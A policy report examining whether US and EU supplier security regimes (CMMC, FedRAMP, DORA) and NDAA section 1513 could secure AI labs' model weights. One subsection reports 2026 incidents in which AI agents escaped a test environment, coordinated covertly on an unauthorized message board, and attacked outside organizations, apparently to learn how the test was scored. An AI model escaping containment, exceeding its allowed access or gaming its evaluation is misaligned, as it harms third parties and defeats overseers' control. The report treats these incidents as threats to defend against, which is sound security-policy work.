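# Government supplier security regimes (CMMC, FedRAMP, DORA) as templates for AI labs

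## The three regimes and the question of AI labs

A supplier security regime is a set of rules a government uses to make private companies protect information or services that the state or the public depends on. The United States has two large ones. The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) covers companies that work for the Pentagon, and the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) covers cloud services that federal agencies use. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers banks, insurers and other financial firms, as well as the technology companies that supply them.

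CMMC, FedRAMP and DORA were not written with AI labs in mind. AI labs, or frontier developers, are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, and the most valuable thing a thief could take from them is the model weights, which are stored as files. If a government decided that the weights matter to national security, it would need a way to make labs protect them. It could write new rules or borrow parts of existing regimes. It is not obvious which parts would work, because the three regimes protect different things by different means, and in July 2026 the Pentagon suspended the outside assessments that CMMC was supposed to rely on.

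### Why governments regulate their suppliers' security

States depend on systems owned by private firms, which build their weapons and host their email, and sensitive information goes to whichever firms do the work, including small subcontractors. MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* reports an example that Allison Giddens, co-owner of a precision manufacturer in Georgia, gave to a House subcommittee in November 2026. A subcontractor that only heat-treats metal parts still needs technical information, and a small workshop ends up holding defense data because no one can cleanly separate the details it needs from the rest of an engineering drawing.

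European finance depends on outside providers. Financial firms reported 3,383 major technology incidents in 2025, and about 29% of them began with a failure at an outside provider, according to Mondaq's *ESAs Publish First Annual Report On Major ICT-related Incidents Under DORA* (2026), which summarizes the regulators' count.

Dependence justifies regulation only when suppliers have too little reason to protect themselves. This is usually the case, because a supplier does not bear the full loss from a breach. Suppose a security measure costs a machine shop $50,000 a year and cuts its yearly chance of a serious breach from 3% to 1%. A breach would cost the shop $1 million in repairs and lost business, and would cost the government $100 million to redesign a part whose weaknesses an adversary now knows. The measure would save the shop an average of $20,000 a year (2% of $1 million), so the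 shop sensibly declines to buy it. The economic case for a rule is the gap between that figure and the roughly $2 million a year that the measure would save the shop and the government together.

A customer could in principle close that gap by paying for better security in the contract price, but it cannot easily tell from outside whether it got what it paid for. The Pentagon had this problem. Its contracts already required protection of sensitive data, and CMMC mainly added checks. The program's purpose, according to the Department of War's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Program Final Rule Published*, is to verify that contractors comply with existing protections. (The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.)

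EU legislators made a similar argument about spillover. The recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), DORA's formal title, describe how an incident at any one of roughly 22,000 financial entities could spread to the rest, and how a breach at one firm might set off a run on others.

### CMMC, FedRAMP and DORA

CMMC applies to Pentagon contractors and subcontractors that hold either of two kinds of unclassified information. The Department of War's *About CMMC* defines federal contract information as material not meant for the public that a company receives or produces under a government contract. It defines controlled unclassified information (CUI) as information that the government, or someone acting for it, creates or possesses, and that a law, regulation or government-wide policy places under handling controls. Companies with only federal contract information need Level 1, which has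 15 security requirements. Companies with CUI generally need Level 2, which has 110 requirements, all from the US standards institute's NIST SP 800-171. Level 3 adds further protection for the more sensitive programs. The Pentagon's chief information officer runs the scheme.

CMMC has been delayed repeatedly. The Pentagon announced it in early 2020 and issued an interim rule that September, with five levels and a five-year phase-in. The rule drew about 750 public comments (Federal Register, 2024), and in March 2021 the department began an internal review. The redesign of November 2021 cut the five levels to three and let more companies assess themselves. The department did not publish the rule for the new program until October 2024, or the companion rule that put it into contracts until September 2025. Under the companion rule, a contracting officer must look up a bidder's CMMC status before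 making an award. The phase-in began on 10 November 2025 with self-assessments. Level 2 certifications are planned from 10 November 2026, Level 3 in 2027 and full coverage in 2028 (MeriTalk, 2026).

On 13 July 2026 the Pentagon halted that later schedule by suspending the second phase. It cited compliance costs and a shortage of assessors, and set up a task force to review the program. The self-assessments remain, as does the older contract clause that requires companies to protect the data. The pause was still in force when the House subcommittee met on 18 November. Nearly seven years after the announcement, certification by an outside assessor has not become a general condition of defense work.

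FedRAMP applies to cloud providers that want federal agencies as customers, and it protects the federal data that those agencies put into the providers' services. The General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's common purchasing, runs the program, and accredited private firms known as 3PAOs conduct the assessments. The White House budget office created it in December 2011 so that many agencies could rely on one assessment instead of each conducting its own, and Congress wrote it into statute in December 2022. As of December 2026, the program is moving from Rev5, which takes new submissions until 11 June 2027 according to MeriTalk's *FedRAMP Finalizes 2026 Cloud Authorization Rules* (2026), to FedRAMP 20x, which relies more on measurable and automated evidence. AI companies already go through it. Will (2026), in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class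 C’ certification*, reported that Perplexity, an AI search company, was the first to complete the full 20x process at the class nearest the old "moderate" level. Because the program exists to protect federal data, model weights in the same system may get some protection, but only as a by-product.

DORA is a statute, and it binds firms whether or not they sell anything to a government. Article 2 lists 20 kinds of financial entity, from banks and insurers to crypto-asset and crowdfunding services, and adds suppliers of information and communication technology. It exempts some small players, such as pension institutions whose schemes have no more than 15 members in total. DORA protects the network and information systems behind financial firms' business, so that finance keeps working through disruptions. National supervisors enforce it on the financial firms, while the three EU authorities for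 banking, insurance and securities jointly designate the suppliers they consider critical and oversee those directly. The EU adopted the regulation on 14 December 2022, and under Article 64 it has applied since 17 January 2025.

In November 2025 the authorities designated 19 critical providers under DORA, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but not Anthropic or OpenAI. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that officials at a Paris conference on 2 December 2026 thought dedicated AI developers were likely to meet the criteria in future, though nobody has set a timetable. DORA will affect a lab that sells to European banks sooner than that, because the banks must write audit rights and incident-notification duties into their contracts. The regulation covers suppliers because banks depend on them, and Article 1 leaves member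 states' responsibility for defence and national security untouched, so DORA should not be read as Europe's response to the theft of model weights.

### Model weights, and why stealing them is different

An AI model of the kind these companies sell is a very long list of numbers, called weights. When a user types a question, fairly standard software turns the text into numbers, combines them with the weights through a long series of multiplications and additions, and turns the result back into text. Nearly all of the difference in capability between models comes from the values of the weights. The developer finds those values by training the model, which takes months of computation on many thousands of specialized chips and repeatedly makes slight adjustments to the weights to improve the model's outputs.

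Copying a trained model costs almost nothing compared with training it. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. That fits on a portable drive, and a connection of one gigabit per second could transfer it in a little over two hours.

Anyone who has a model's weights, suitable chips and some software to run them has the model's capabilities without repeating the research or the training. Stolen drawings for a jet engine, by contrast, help a great deal, but the thief still needs the alloys, machine tools, test stands and engineers who understand the designers' choices to build a working engine.

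The thief can also use the model without the developer's supervision. Customers normally reach a model through the developer's own servers, where the developer can log requests, block some of them and close accounts, but a stolen copy can run elsewhere. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests doesn't offer much protection either, because anyone who has the weights can train the model further and weaken those refusals.

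No one can recall a stolen document or a stolen model, but the owner of a document can often make it worthless by changing the codes, moving the equipment, or redesigning the part. An AI developer can't do this to a stolen model. It can patch the model on its own servers, but the stolen copy keeps every capability it had on the day of the theft. The loss shrinks as newer models overtake the stolen one, and a thief with few chips could run it only on a small scale. However, the developer doesn't control the thief's hardware and only partly controls how quickly its own model goes out of date.

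Each of the existing regimes tolerates some failure, which matters to anyone borrowing from them for AI labs. Under CMMC's Level 2, a company can win a contract with some requirements unmet if it closes the gaps within 180 days. That may be reasonable for a parts supplier, but it is a long time to leave a serious gap open at a lab whose weights could be stolen in an afternoon. DORA goes further in the same direction, since its central concept is resilience, the ability to keep operating and to recover. A bank that restores payments two hours after an attack has done much of what the regulation is for, but restoring a lab's service that quickly would not undo the theft of its weights.

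CMMC and FedRAMP protect information that the government owns or that a company holds on the government's behalf. A model that a lab trains with its own money, for commercial sale, does not obviously fit either description.

### The parts of a regime

The three regimes differ, but each can be broken down into much the same six parts. The protected asset is the thing whose loss or failure the government wants to prevent. The legal hook is the contract clause, licence condition or statute that makes the supplier's duty binding. The control baseline is the list of security requirements the supplier must meet. The assessor, which can be the supplier itself, a private firm or a government body, decides whether the supplier meets them. Approval lets the supplier sell or operate, and the penalty is what happens to a supplier that falls short or lies about its compliance.

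DORA fits the scheme a little awkwardly because it has no approval step of its own for technology suppliers. The authorities designate a provider as critical and then supervise it while it continues to do business.

This report treats the parts separately because a government can change one and keep the others. In July 2026, for example, the Pentagon withdrew the outside assessors but kept the asset, the contract clause and the 110 requirements. A proposal to "apply CMMC to AI labs" could therefore mean several different things, depending on which parts its sponsor has in mind. The following sections cover the parts in the order given above, and the table shows what each part consists of in each regime as of December 2026.

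| Part | CMMC | FedRAMP | DORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected asset | Federal contract information and CUI | Federal data in cloud services | Financial firms' network and information systems |
| Legal hook | Defense contract clauses | Statute and federal purchasing policy | EU regulation, directly binding |
| Control baseline | 15 requirements at Level 1, 110 at Level 2 | NIST controls (Rev5) or security outcomes (20x) | Duties on risk management, incident reporting, testing and supplier contracts |
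| Assessor | The contractor itself; some government checks | Accredited private firms (3PAOs) | Financial supervisors; EU overseers for critical providers |
| Approval | CMMC status on file before contract award | FedRAMP certification, then the agency's own decision | None in advance; designation of critical providers |
| Penalty | No award; False Claims Act liability for false statements | Loss of certification | Supervisory measures and financial penalties |

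## Deciding what must be protected and from whom

The designers of a security regime must first decide what it protects, because the legal basis, the controls and the assessor's job all depend on that choice. A rule that covers too little leaves a copy of the weights unprotected, while one that covers too much makes the lab spend money and attention on securing things like payroll software. The designers must also decide which attackers the lab should be able to withstand, since a system that keeps out criminals may do little against an intelligence agency.

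### Where the three regimes draw the line

Under CMMC, the duty to protect controlled unclassified information (CUI) follows the information wherever it goes, including to subcontractors. *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, explains that a Pentagon program manager sets the CMMC level for each contract according to how sensitive the data is. The definition of CUI it reproduces expressly excludes information that a company keeps in its own systems, unless the information came from a federal agency or was created or held for one. That exclusion applies to a lab's commercial models, so extending CMMC to weights would require a new category of information as well as a new contract clause.

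FedRAMP applies to a system, whose boundary the cloud provider draws around the parts of its service that handle federal data. An assessor examines what is inside. The agency rates its data low, moderate or high according to the harm that a leak, corruption or an outage would do. If a lab serves a model to an agency from a dedicated group of servers, the boundary includes those servers and their copy of the weights but not an identical copy on the lab's research cluster, even though either copy would be equally useful to a thief.

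DORA bases its requirements for a supplier on the function the supplier supports. Article 3 defines a critical or important function as, roughly, one whose disruption would materially impair a financial firm's performance or the soundness or continuity of its services. A cloud company that hosts a bank's payments must therefore accept stricter contract terms than one that runs the bank's canteen bookings, even if the technology is the same. Stealing a model's weights does not interrupt any service, so this test would miss it almost entirely.

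CMMC's approach is the closest of these to what a rule on model weights needs, but its boundary has caused so much trouble that the Pentagon is now reviewing it.

### How CUI scoping went wrong

Protection by information type only works if somebody labels the information correctly. The Pentagon or a large contractor marks a document as CUI and passes it down the supply chain, and each company that receives it follows the label. When the label is missing or vague, the recipient has to guess. It could lose the contract or face a false-claims suit if it protects the document too little, so it has good reason to treat everything as sensitive. Whoever marks the document also has little reason to avoid over-marking, since somebody else pays for the extra protection.

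Overmarking becomes more expensive as data passes to subcontractors. Suppose an engineering package holds 300 files, 12 of which contain CUI, and the main contractor marks the whole package as CUI and sends it to eight subcontractors. All eight now have to meet the 110 requirements of Level 2, even though only two of them need any of the 12 files.

Such complaints predate the July 2026 pause. Snodgrass (2025), in *CMMC Update*, quotes House defense bill language directing the Pentagon to report by March 2026 on how to better identify and designate sensitive unclassified information, including data older than the CUI label. At a June 2026 House hearing, a contractor named Jaworowski complained that people were now calling anything unclassified CUI for the sake of CMMC, according to Legis1. Secureframe (2026), a compliance vendor, reports that industry groups told the Pentagon that summer that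 poor marking leads the department and its main contractors to apply blanket requirements to subcontractors, including some that will never handle CUI. By September the department was reviewing more than 1,100 responses totaling over 10,000 pages, and inconsistent marking was among the concerns it was considering, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026).

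The fullest account came on 18 November 2026, when small contractors testified to the House Small Business Subcommittee on Contracting and Infrastructure. MeriTalk reports that the witnesses described companies securing entire data packages, and every system that handles them, because a small subset needed protection. Allison Giddens, the Georgia manufacturer who gave the heat-treatment example, argued that contractors cannot be expected to protect information appropriately if the government has not identified it. She wanted agencies to mark CUI accurately at the source and to let subcontractors query a marking directly and get an answer by a set deadline.

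Lyndon Lattie, who runs the five-person company SmartCert, told the subcommittee that a Pentagon task force had concluded that clearer marking could do the most to reduce the number of companies bearing CMMC's costs. The task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps in October, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). Lattie and another witness, Dave Dimlich of the reseller SD3IT, also proposed secure online environments where suppliers could work with sensitive data without storing it. Giddens thought this would help after bidding, when companies are left with files they no longer need, but machinists would still have printed drawings on the shop floor.

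Most of this evidence comes from companies that would save money under a narrower definition, and MeriTalk's report of the hearing gives no figure for how much material is mislabeled. The complaint is still fairly convincing because it comes from companies in different parts of the supply chain, and because the trade group PSC, which also made it, asked the Pentagon to improve the marking and opposed weakening the requirements.

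### Marking weights instead of documents

Model weights should be much easier to mark than engineering drawings. A lab knows which files hold its models, the files are very large, and few people need to read them directly. The US research organization RAND gave similar reasons for limiting its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* to weights. A model's architecture, by contrast, is small enough for an engineer to memorize and take out of the building.

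A regime that tried to cover everything valuable at a lab would run into the same trouble. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) deals with the techniques and know-how that make models better, which are spread across source code, documents, conversations and people's memories. A brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give some of them away. These insights may be worth as much to a rival as the weights. But a legal duty to protect them would require someone to decide whether each notebook and chat message counts, and the Pentagon's contractors have struggled with that kind of decision. It seems wiser to regulate weights as their own category and deal with insights separately.

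Even a rule limited to weights needs a careful definition of them. Labs save intermediate copies during training, compress models so that they need less computing power, and train them further for special purposes. A definition that named only the finished file would miss a copy saved the day before training ended, which might be nearly as capable. A better definition would cover any file from which someone could run the protected model or a close equivalent. The duty to protect a model should also end at some point. RAND excludes models that developers have published openly, because guarding one copy is pointless when anyone can download another. A similar argument applies to a model that freely available ones have clearly surpassed.

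Somebody also has to decide which models are dangerous or valuable enough to cover. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for the highest level of security, leaves the capability threshold to the lab. That is reasonable for a voluntary standard. Under a mandatory one, the lab would have to pay to protect every model above the threshold, so it would be tempted to set the threshold high. This is the opposite of the Pentagon's problem with CUI. A government body would avoid some of both errors if it published the threshold and answered labs' questions about it by a deadline, as Giddens asked for CUI.

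### RAND's five levels

A list of protected models doesn't specify how strong the protection has to be. The most widely used scale for this is the one RAND published in 2024. It defines each security level by the attacker that a system should withstand, so two labs with quite different technology can in principle be at the same level.

| Level | Attack the system should withstand | Typical attackers |
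|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyists, and experienced hackers who attack at random |
| SL2 | Opportunistic attacks by professionals, with moderate effort | Individual professional hackers, or capable groups for whom the target is a low priority |
| SL3 | Attacks by crime syndicates and by insiders | Major criminal groups, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
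| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber institutions | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies that can mount more than 100 such operations a year |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | The strongest states, in the handful of operations they care about most |

To build the scale, RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 attack routes in nine categories, ranging from unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribery, armed break-ins and military takeover. With the experts' help, they scored from 1 to 5 how feasible each route was for each class of attacker. They then generally assigned the defense against each route to the lowest level whose attacker could plausibly use it.

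Eight of the 38 routes were probably out of reach for the attackers at SL1 to SL3 but feasible for those at SL4 or SL5. The levels are therefore not evenly spaced, and a lab could meet SL3 in full but have no defense against several methods that a state would use. Strength in one area also doesn't make up for weakness in another, since most of the categories offer an independent path to the weights. RAND gives the example of a well-defended company that keeps a second, less secure copy of them.

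The scale has limits as a legal standard, and RAND describes its benchmarks as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and argued about details at SL3. They disagreed about fundamentals at the higher levels, where some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone and others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. A government could therefore write SL2 or SL3 into law with some confidence. Experts dispute what SL4 and SL5 should require, but those are the levels that matter if the worry is theft by a foreign state. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 not achievable with the means then available.

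### Work on SL5, and where the labs stand

Since then the most detailed work has gone into SL5. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025 that brings together security staff from labs, data center companies and government, wants labs to be able to reach that level by 2028 or 2029 and to activate it within six months of deciding to. Its March 2026 draft, by Thiergart and colleagues, defines the attacker as the equivalent of 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with up to $1 billion. The draft starts with what takes years to prepare, such as buildings and hardware. Besides model weights, its critical assets include research software, the data that goes into a model (which an attacker could poison) and the outputs (which a rival could use to train an imitation).

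*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, who led the 2024 RAND report, proposes a national program with the same goal. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) focuses instead on the data centers that train frontier models. It treats them as a distinct class of infrastructure, with state attackers and sophisticated insiders as the expected threat. Compliance with a rule based on buildings would be easy to inspect, but the rule would miss any copy of a model that leaves the building.

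The labs' distance from these levels is hard to judge. In a May 2025 talk, Thiergart (2025, *Security*) estimated that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 or moving solidly into SL3, a few might have begun on SL4, and some were much further behind. She noted that this was her own estimate and that no lab states its level publicly. Her guess is probably better informed than most, because she co-leads the task force and talks to the labs, but it is now a year and a half old.

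The security information that labs do publish is difficult to compare. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in its 2025 versions, uses RAND's scale directly. It recommends security at about SL2 for models that reach certain thresholds for dangerous capability, and about SL4 for a model that could automate AI research. These levels are targets that depend on a model's capabilities, not descriptions of Google's current defenses. Anthropic has its own scale. In May 2025 it announced that it had put its ASL-3 security standard in place for Claude Opus 4. That standard is meant to stop criminals, corporate spies and most other non-state attackers, but it does not cover state operations aimed specifically at the company. Anthropic rewrote the underlying policy in February 2026. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rates models "High" or "Critical" according to their capabilities and requires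 safeguards to match, so a "Critical" rating describes the model's danger rather than the strength of its security.

A regulator could not determine a lab's RAND level from any of these documents. It would have to require labs to state, using the same terms, which attackers they claim to withstand, and then have someone test those claims.

### The model as an attacker

The supplier regimes assume that attackers are people. RAND's SL3 covers insider threats, but only from employees. Events in 2026 made that assumption look incomplete.

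In July 2026, AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own) broke out of a cybersecurity test at OpenAI and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible and published the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* in August. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, published its own investigation the same month. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that the attack's main purpose was to find out how the test was scored. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency.

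In these cases the agents broke into other organizations' systems rather than copying their own weights out of the lab. Still, an agent that can leave a test environment and enter another organization's network has much of the skill needed to steal weights. Inside the lab, it also starts from a better position than an outside hacker, because an agent that writes code for an engineer may hold the engineer's passwords and permissions. Thiergart had argued in her 2025 talk that labs should treat their models as a new type of insider threat. The 2026 draft standard names this danger and notes that defenses against states overlap substantially with defenses against a misbehaving model, but it leaves measures specific to misaligned models to later versions.

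A rule's scope should therefore count agents as users. If an agent's account can reach the weights, the systems it runs on should be in scope, just as an employee's would be. Given the word "supposedly" in the account of the OpenAI incident, a lab should not be able to exclude a test environment just because a network diagram shows it as isolated. Someone should first have to try to break out of the environment.

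### A scoping example

An imaginary lab has 3,000 staff and one model that the government wants protected. The lab trained the model on its own cluster and serves customers from four sites, two of which belong to a cloud partner. One outside evaluator runs a copy on its own hardware, and another tests the model over the internet. Twenty-five researchers keep copies on their laptops, which Thiergart said still happened at some labs in 2025. The legislature is choosing between a rule for "all company systems" and a rule for "systems that can read the weights".

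| System | "All company systems" | "Systems that can read the weights" |
|---|---|---|
| Training cluster | Covered | Covered |
| Lab's own two inference sites | Covered | Covered |
| Cloud partner's two inference sites | Not covered | Covered |
| Evaluator with its own copy | Not covered | Covered |
| Evaluator testing over the internet | Not covered | Not covered |
| 25 laptops with copies | Covered | Covered until the lab deletes the copies |
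| 2,975 other laptops, email, payroll | Covered | Not covered |

The rule for all company systems, though it sounds stricter, leaves out three places from which a thief could take the complete model, because the lab does not own them. It also covers thousands of devices that have never held a weight file. The legislature could extend the rule to the lab's partners, but it would then cover the cloud company's payroll systems too.

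The two rules also give the lab different incentives to delete copies of the weights. Under the rule for systems that can read the weights, deleting the 25 laptop copies takes 25 devices out of scope, and the lab also saves money by deleting any other copy it can do without. RAND recommends this kind of consolidation anyway. Under the rule for all company systems, the laptops stay in scope whether or not the lab deletes the copies.

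Read literally, the narrower rule could miss systems that an attacker could use to reach the weights. The server that checks employees' identities and the system that installs software on the inference machines may both be unable to open a weight file. But an attacker who controls the identity server can grant himself access, and one who controls the software system can install a program that copies the weights. The rule should therefore cover systems that can read the weights or change who or what can read them. CMMC's scoping rules similarly include equipment that provides security for CUI, even if it never touches the data. The evaluator who works over the internet stays outside the rule under either wording. The evaluator could still use the model's answers to train an imitation, which RAND counts among the 38 attack routes, but limiting what outside users may do with the service would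 address that better than a rule about the evaluator's computers.

The number of systems the longer wording adds depends on how the lab organizes its work. If 60 administrators control access and a second person must approve every change to the inference software, it might add 60 laptops and a few dozen servers. If any engineer can change that software alone, it adds every engineer's laptop and every coding agent that works under an engineer's account. Thiergart and colleagues limit the number by setting two security boundaries. Systems with direct access to the weights sit in small "weight enclaves" that run only approved code. Researchers work, and AI models conduct experiments, in a wider protected network outside the enclaves.

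## Imposing security duties through government contracts

A lab doesn't have to follow a list of protected systems until some source of law requires it to. When a government needs to act quickly, the easiest source is often the purchase contract, because a buyer can set conditions on its own spending without first gaining authority over a whole industry. CMMC and FedRAMP both rely on government purchasing, but CMMC's conditions apply to the seller, while FedRAMP's apply mainly to the agency that buys.

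### From clause to duty

Pentagon contracting officers take most of their security terms from the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), the department's purchasing rulebook. Its basic security clause, *252.204-7012 Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024), usually shortened to 7012, requires a contractor to provide "adequate security" on all its unclassified systems that handle covered defense information. For most companies that means meeting the 110 requirements of NIST SP 800-171, which they had to implement by the end of 2017, so the duty is years older than CMMC. A company can ask the Pentagon's chief information officer to waive a requirement that doesn't apply to it, or to accept a substitute that works equally well.

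The same clause requires the contractor to report an incident within 72 hours of discovering it and send any malicious software it isolates to the Pentagon's Cyber Crime Center. The contractor must also keep copies of the affected systems for at least 90 days and give investigators access if they ask. Under *Subpart 204.73*, the DFARS rules on using the clause, a reported incident is not by itself evidence of inadequate security. Companies might otherwise hide breaches. A rule for AI labs could copy that provision almost unchanged. The government would at least learn within days of a breach's discovery that someone else might have the model.

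CMMC adds a requirement to prove compliance. Solicitations for contracts involving protected information include the notice *252.204-7025 Notice of Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Level Requirements* (2025), where the contracting officer fills in the CMMC level bidders need. A bidder that assesses itself enters its results in a Pentagon database, receives an identifier for each system it assessed, and lists the identifiers in its proposal. A bidder cannot win the award without both a current CMMC status and a current statement of compliance.

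The winning contractor then works under *252.204-7021 Contractor Compliance With the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Level Requirements* (2025). This clause (7021) requires the contractor to keep its CMMC status for the duration of the contract and to have a company official affirm its compliance every year. A knowingly false affirmation carries liability under the False Claims Act.

Subcontractors have no contract with the Pentagon, so the main contractor must pass the duties on. It must copy 7012 without alteration into any subcontract that involves covered information, and before signing it must make sure the subcontractor has the right CMMC status. Each subcontractor does the same with its own suppliers. A subcontractor that suffers a breach reports it directly to the Pentagon and gives the company above it only the report's number. The main contractor can also require more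 than the government does. Mondaq's summary of the July suspension warns that some companies' subcontracts may still require an outside assessment that the Pentagon has stopped requiring.

This part of the contracting model suits AI labs well. The hypothetical lab in the scoping example had copies of its weights at two of a cloud partner's sites and on an evaluator's hardware. A clause that applied to every copy of the weights would require the lab to bind both companies to its terms before giving them a copy, and the government would not need to identify them in advance.

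### FedRAMP's duty falls on the buyer

No law requires a cloud company to seek FedRAMP authorization, but a company without it gives up most federal customers. The FedRAMP Authorization Act of 2022 and memorandum M-24-15, which the White House budget office issued in July 2024 to carry it out, place duties on federal agencies. An agency may generally put federal data into a cloud service within the program's scope only after the service is authorized. The agency must check for an existing authorization and reuse the earlier assessment as far as practicable. The Act presumes that this assessment is adequate, but the agency's own officials still decide whether to use the service.

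FedRAMP's standards also reach labs through defense contractors. Under the 7012 clause, a contractor that uses an outside cloud service for covered defense information must ensure that the service meets requirements equivalent to FedRAMP's Moderate baseline, and that the provider complies with the clause's rules on incidents and forensic access. For example, an aircraft company can let an engineer paste a controlled drawing into a lab's chatbot only if the lab's service meets those terms. A lab that has never dealt with the Pentagon may therefore take on some of the Pentagon's security requirements to keep the company as a customer.

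### Testing the clauses on a lab's own weights

In that example, the government wants to protect the drawing, and the model is only the tool that processes it. Whether the existing clauses could also protect the model depends on 7012's two-part definition of covered defense information.

The information must be either technical information with a military or space application that is subject to controls on its release, or information in another category in the government's CUI register. It must also be connected to the contract, either because the Pentagon marked and provided it or because the contractor collected, developed, received, transmitted, used or stored it in support of the contract.

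A commercial model could well pass the second part, because a lab that answers the Pentagon's queries with a model is "using" its weights in support of the contract. The first part is the obstacle, because a general-purpose model was not made for a military application and the definition of CUI excludes a lab's own commercial models. The CMMC clause doesn't solve this, because it applies only to systems that hold CUI or federal contract information, and the weights are neither.

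An order can also omit the clauses entirely. Contracting officers leave 7012 out of contracts that are solely for commercially available off-the-shelf items, meaning goods sold to the government in the same form as to the public. A Pentagon office that ordered a lab's standard product without changes might therefore not impose even the ordinary data-protection duties.

The result is different if the lab makes something for the Pentagon. Suppose the department pays a lab to adapt its commercial model for planning aircraft maintenance and sends it 10,000 maintenance records marked as CUI. The lab trains the model further on those records and serves the adapted version to Air Force mechanics. The security duties plainly cover the records. They probably also cover the adapted weights, because the lab developed them under the contract for a military use and someone might be able to extract parts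 of the records from them. But the duties don't cover the original model, which stays on the lab's research cluster. Because the original has nearly all of the adapted version's general ability, a foreign intelligence agency that wanted a powerful model and didn't care about aircraft maintenance would steal that one.

### Section 1513

Congress tried to close this gap in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, the annual law that sets Pentagon policy. Section 1513 (full text in the AGORA database's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*, 2025) orders the Pentagon to develop a framework for the cyber and physical security of the AI it acquires, and then to impose it on suppliers. *CMMC For AI?* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, calls the section an important first.

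The provision covers any AI system that the Pentagon acquires and "all associated components" of its development and deployment. The listed components include model weights, source code, training data, and details of the methods and algorithms. The protected information no longer has to come from the government or have a military purpose. Including methods is ambitious, because they would be at least as hard for a contractor to mark as CUI is.

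The framework must address theft and unintended exposure, tampering, poisoned training data, counterfeit parts and insiders, although the text on insiders refers to the Pentagon's workforce, not the supplier's. It must prioritize the most capable systems, which are of most interest to attackers. The top tier must have protection similar to that of national security systems, a legal category that includes networks used for intelligence work and commanding forces. Section 1513 doesn't set an attacker level like those RAND defined, so the Pentagon would have to decide whether this standard means SL4, SL5 or something else.

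The department must, as far as feasible, base the framework on the NIST 800 series and design it as an extension of existing schemes, including CMMC. It must also weigh the benefits of each requirement against any slowing of AI development. Crowell & Moring notes that CMMC grew out of a provision in the fiscal 2020 act. Extending CMMC could take less time than creating it did, because the database, clauses and levels already exist, but its requirements are now under review.

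How far section 1513 reaches depends heavily on the word "acquired". Labs normally sell access to a model and keep the weights. The argument that the Pentagon has therefore acquired a service and not the system looks weak, because the provision applies to companies that deploy, store or host AI for the department as well as to those that develop it. It is less clear whether a duty to protect the Pentagon's version extends to the original on the research cluster. The phrase about associated components suggests that it does, but the framework's stated purpose, reducing risks to the department from using AI, suggests a narrower duty. On any reading, the section does not cover a model that the lab has finished but not yet sold to the Pentagon, which may be the lab's most capable model.

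The table applies each set of rules to the maintenance example. The last column assumes that the Pentagon has issued the framework and read its authority broadly.

| Item | 7012 and 7021 | FedRAMP | Section 1513 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance records | Covered | Covered inside the hosted service | Covered as training data |
| Weights of the adapted model | Probably covered | Covered inside the hosted service | Covered |
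| Weights of the original, on the research cluster | Not covered | Not covered | Probably covered |
| Weights of an unreleased successor | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered until the Pentagon acquires it |

### Slow progress on the framework

Section 1513 sets no deadline for the framework or the contract rules. It only required the Pentagon to update the congressional defense committees within 180 days, by 16 June 2026. It is not publicly clear whether the department did so. The CMMC clause dates from November 2025, a month before the act became law, and contains nothing about AI or model weights.

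The department's leaders have stressed speed. In *The NDAA*, a commentary on the act's AI provisions, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) contrast section 1513 with a January memo in which Secretary Pete Hegseth declared that "speed wins". They expect the department to lean toward speed when it weighs security against delay, and urge Congress to press for a serious analysis. A presidential memorandum of 5 June gave Hegseth 120 days to review purchasing so that the newest models from several vendors could come into use quickly. None of this forbids strict security rules, but an official who wrote them would slow the adoption of new models, which both the secretary and the president want to speed up.

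Two other provisions of the 2026 act might supply some of the content. Section 1512 required a review of how the Pentagon secures its AI, with findings due by the end of August, according to the Washington Examiner opinion article *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*. Lawfare says section 6601 requires the National Security Agency's AI Security Center to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by foreign states. That is closer to the threat that matters here than anything in NIST SP 800-171, but guidance binds a lab only if a contract or a law refers to it.

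The fiscal 2027 bill does not obviously speed up the process. The summary of the cyber subcommittee's text in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* lists a program for reporting AI incidents within the department and a framework for deploying models rapidly, but no amendment to the 2026 provision. (The new bill's own section 1513 concerns autonomous weapons.) A proposed amendment dated 16 June, posted by the House Rules Committee (2026), calls for strategies to protect the weights of advanced AI systems and for a study of whether the department should lead a secure central project to develop such systems.

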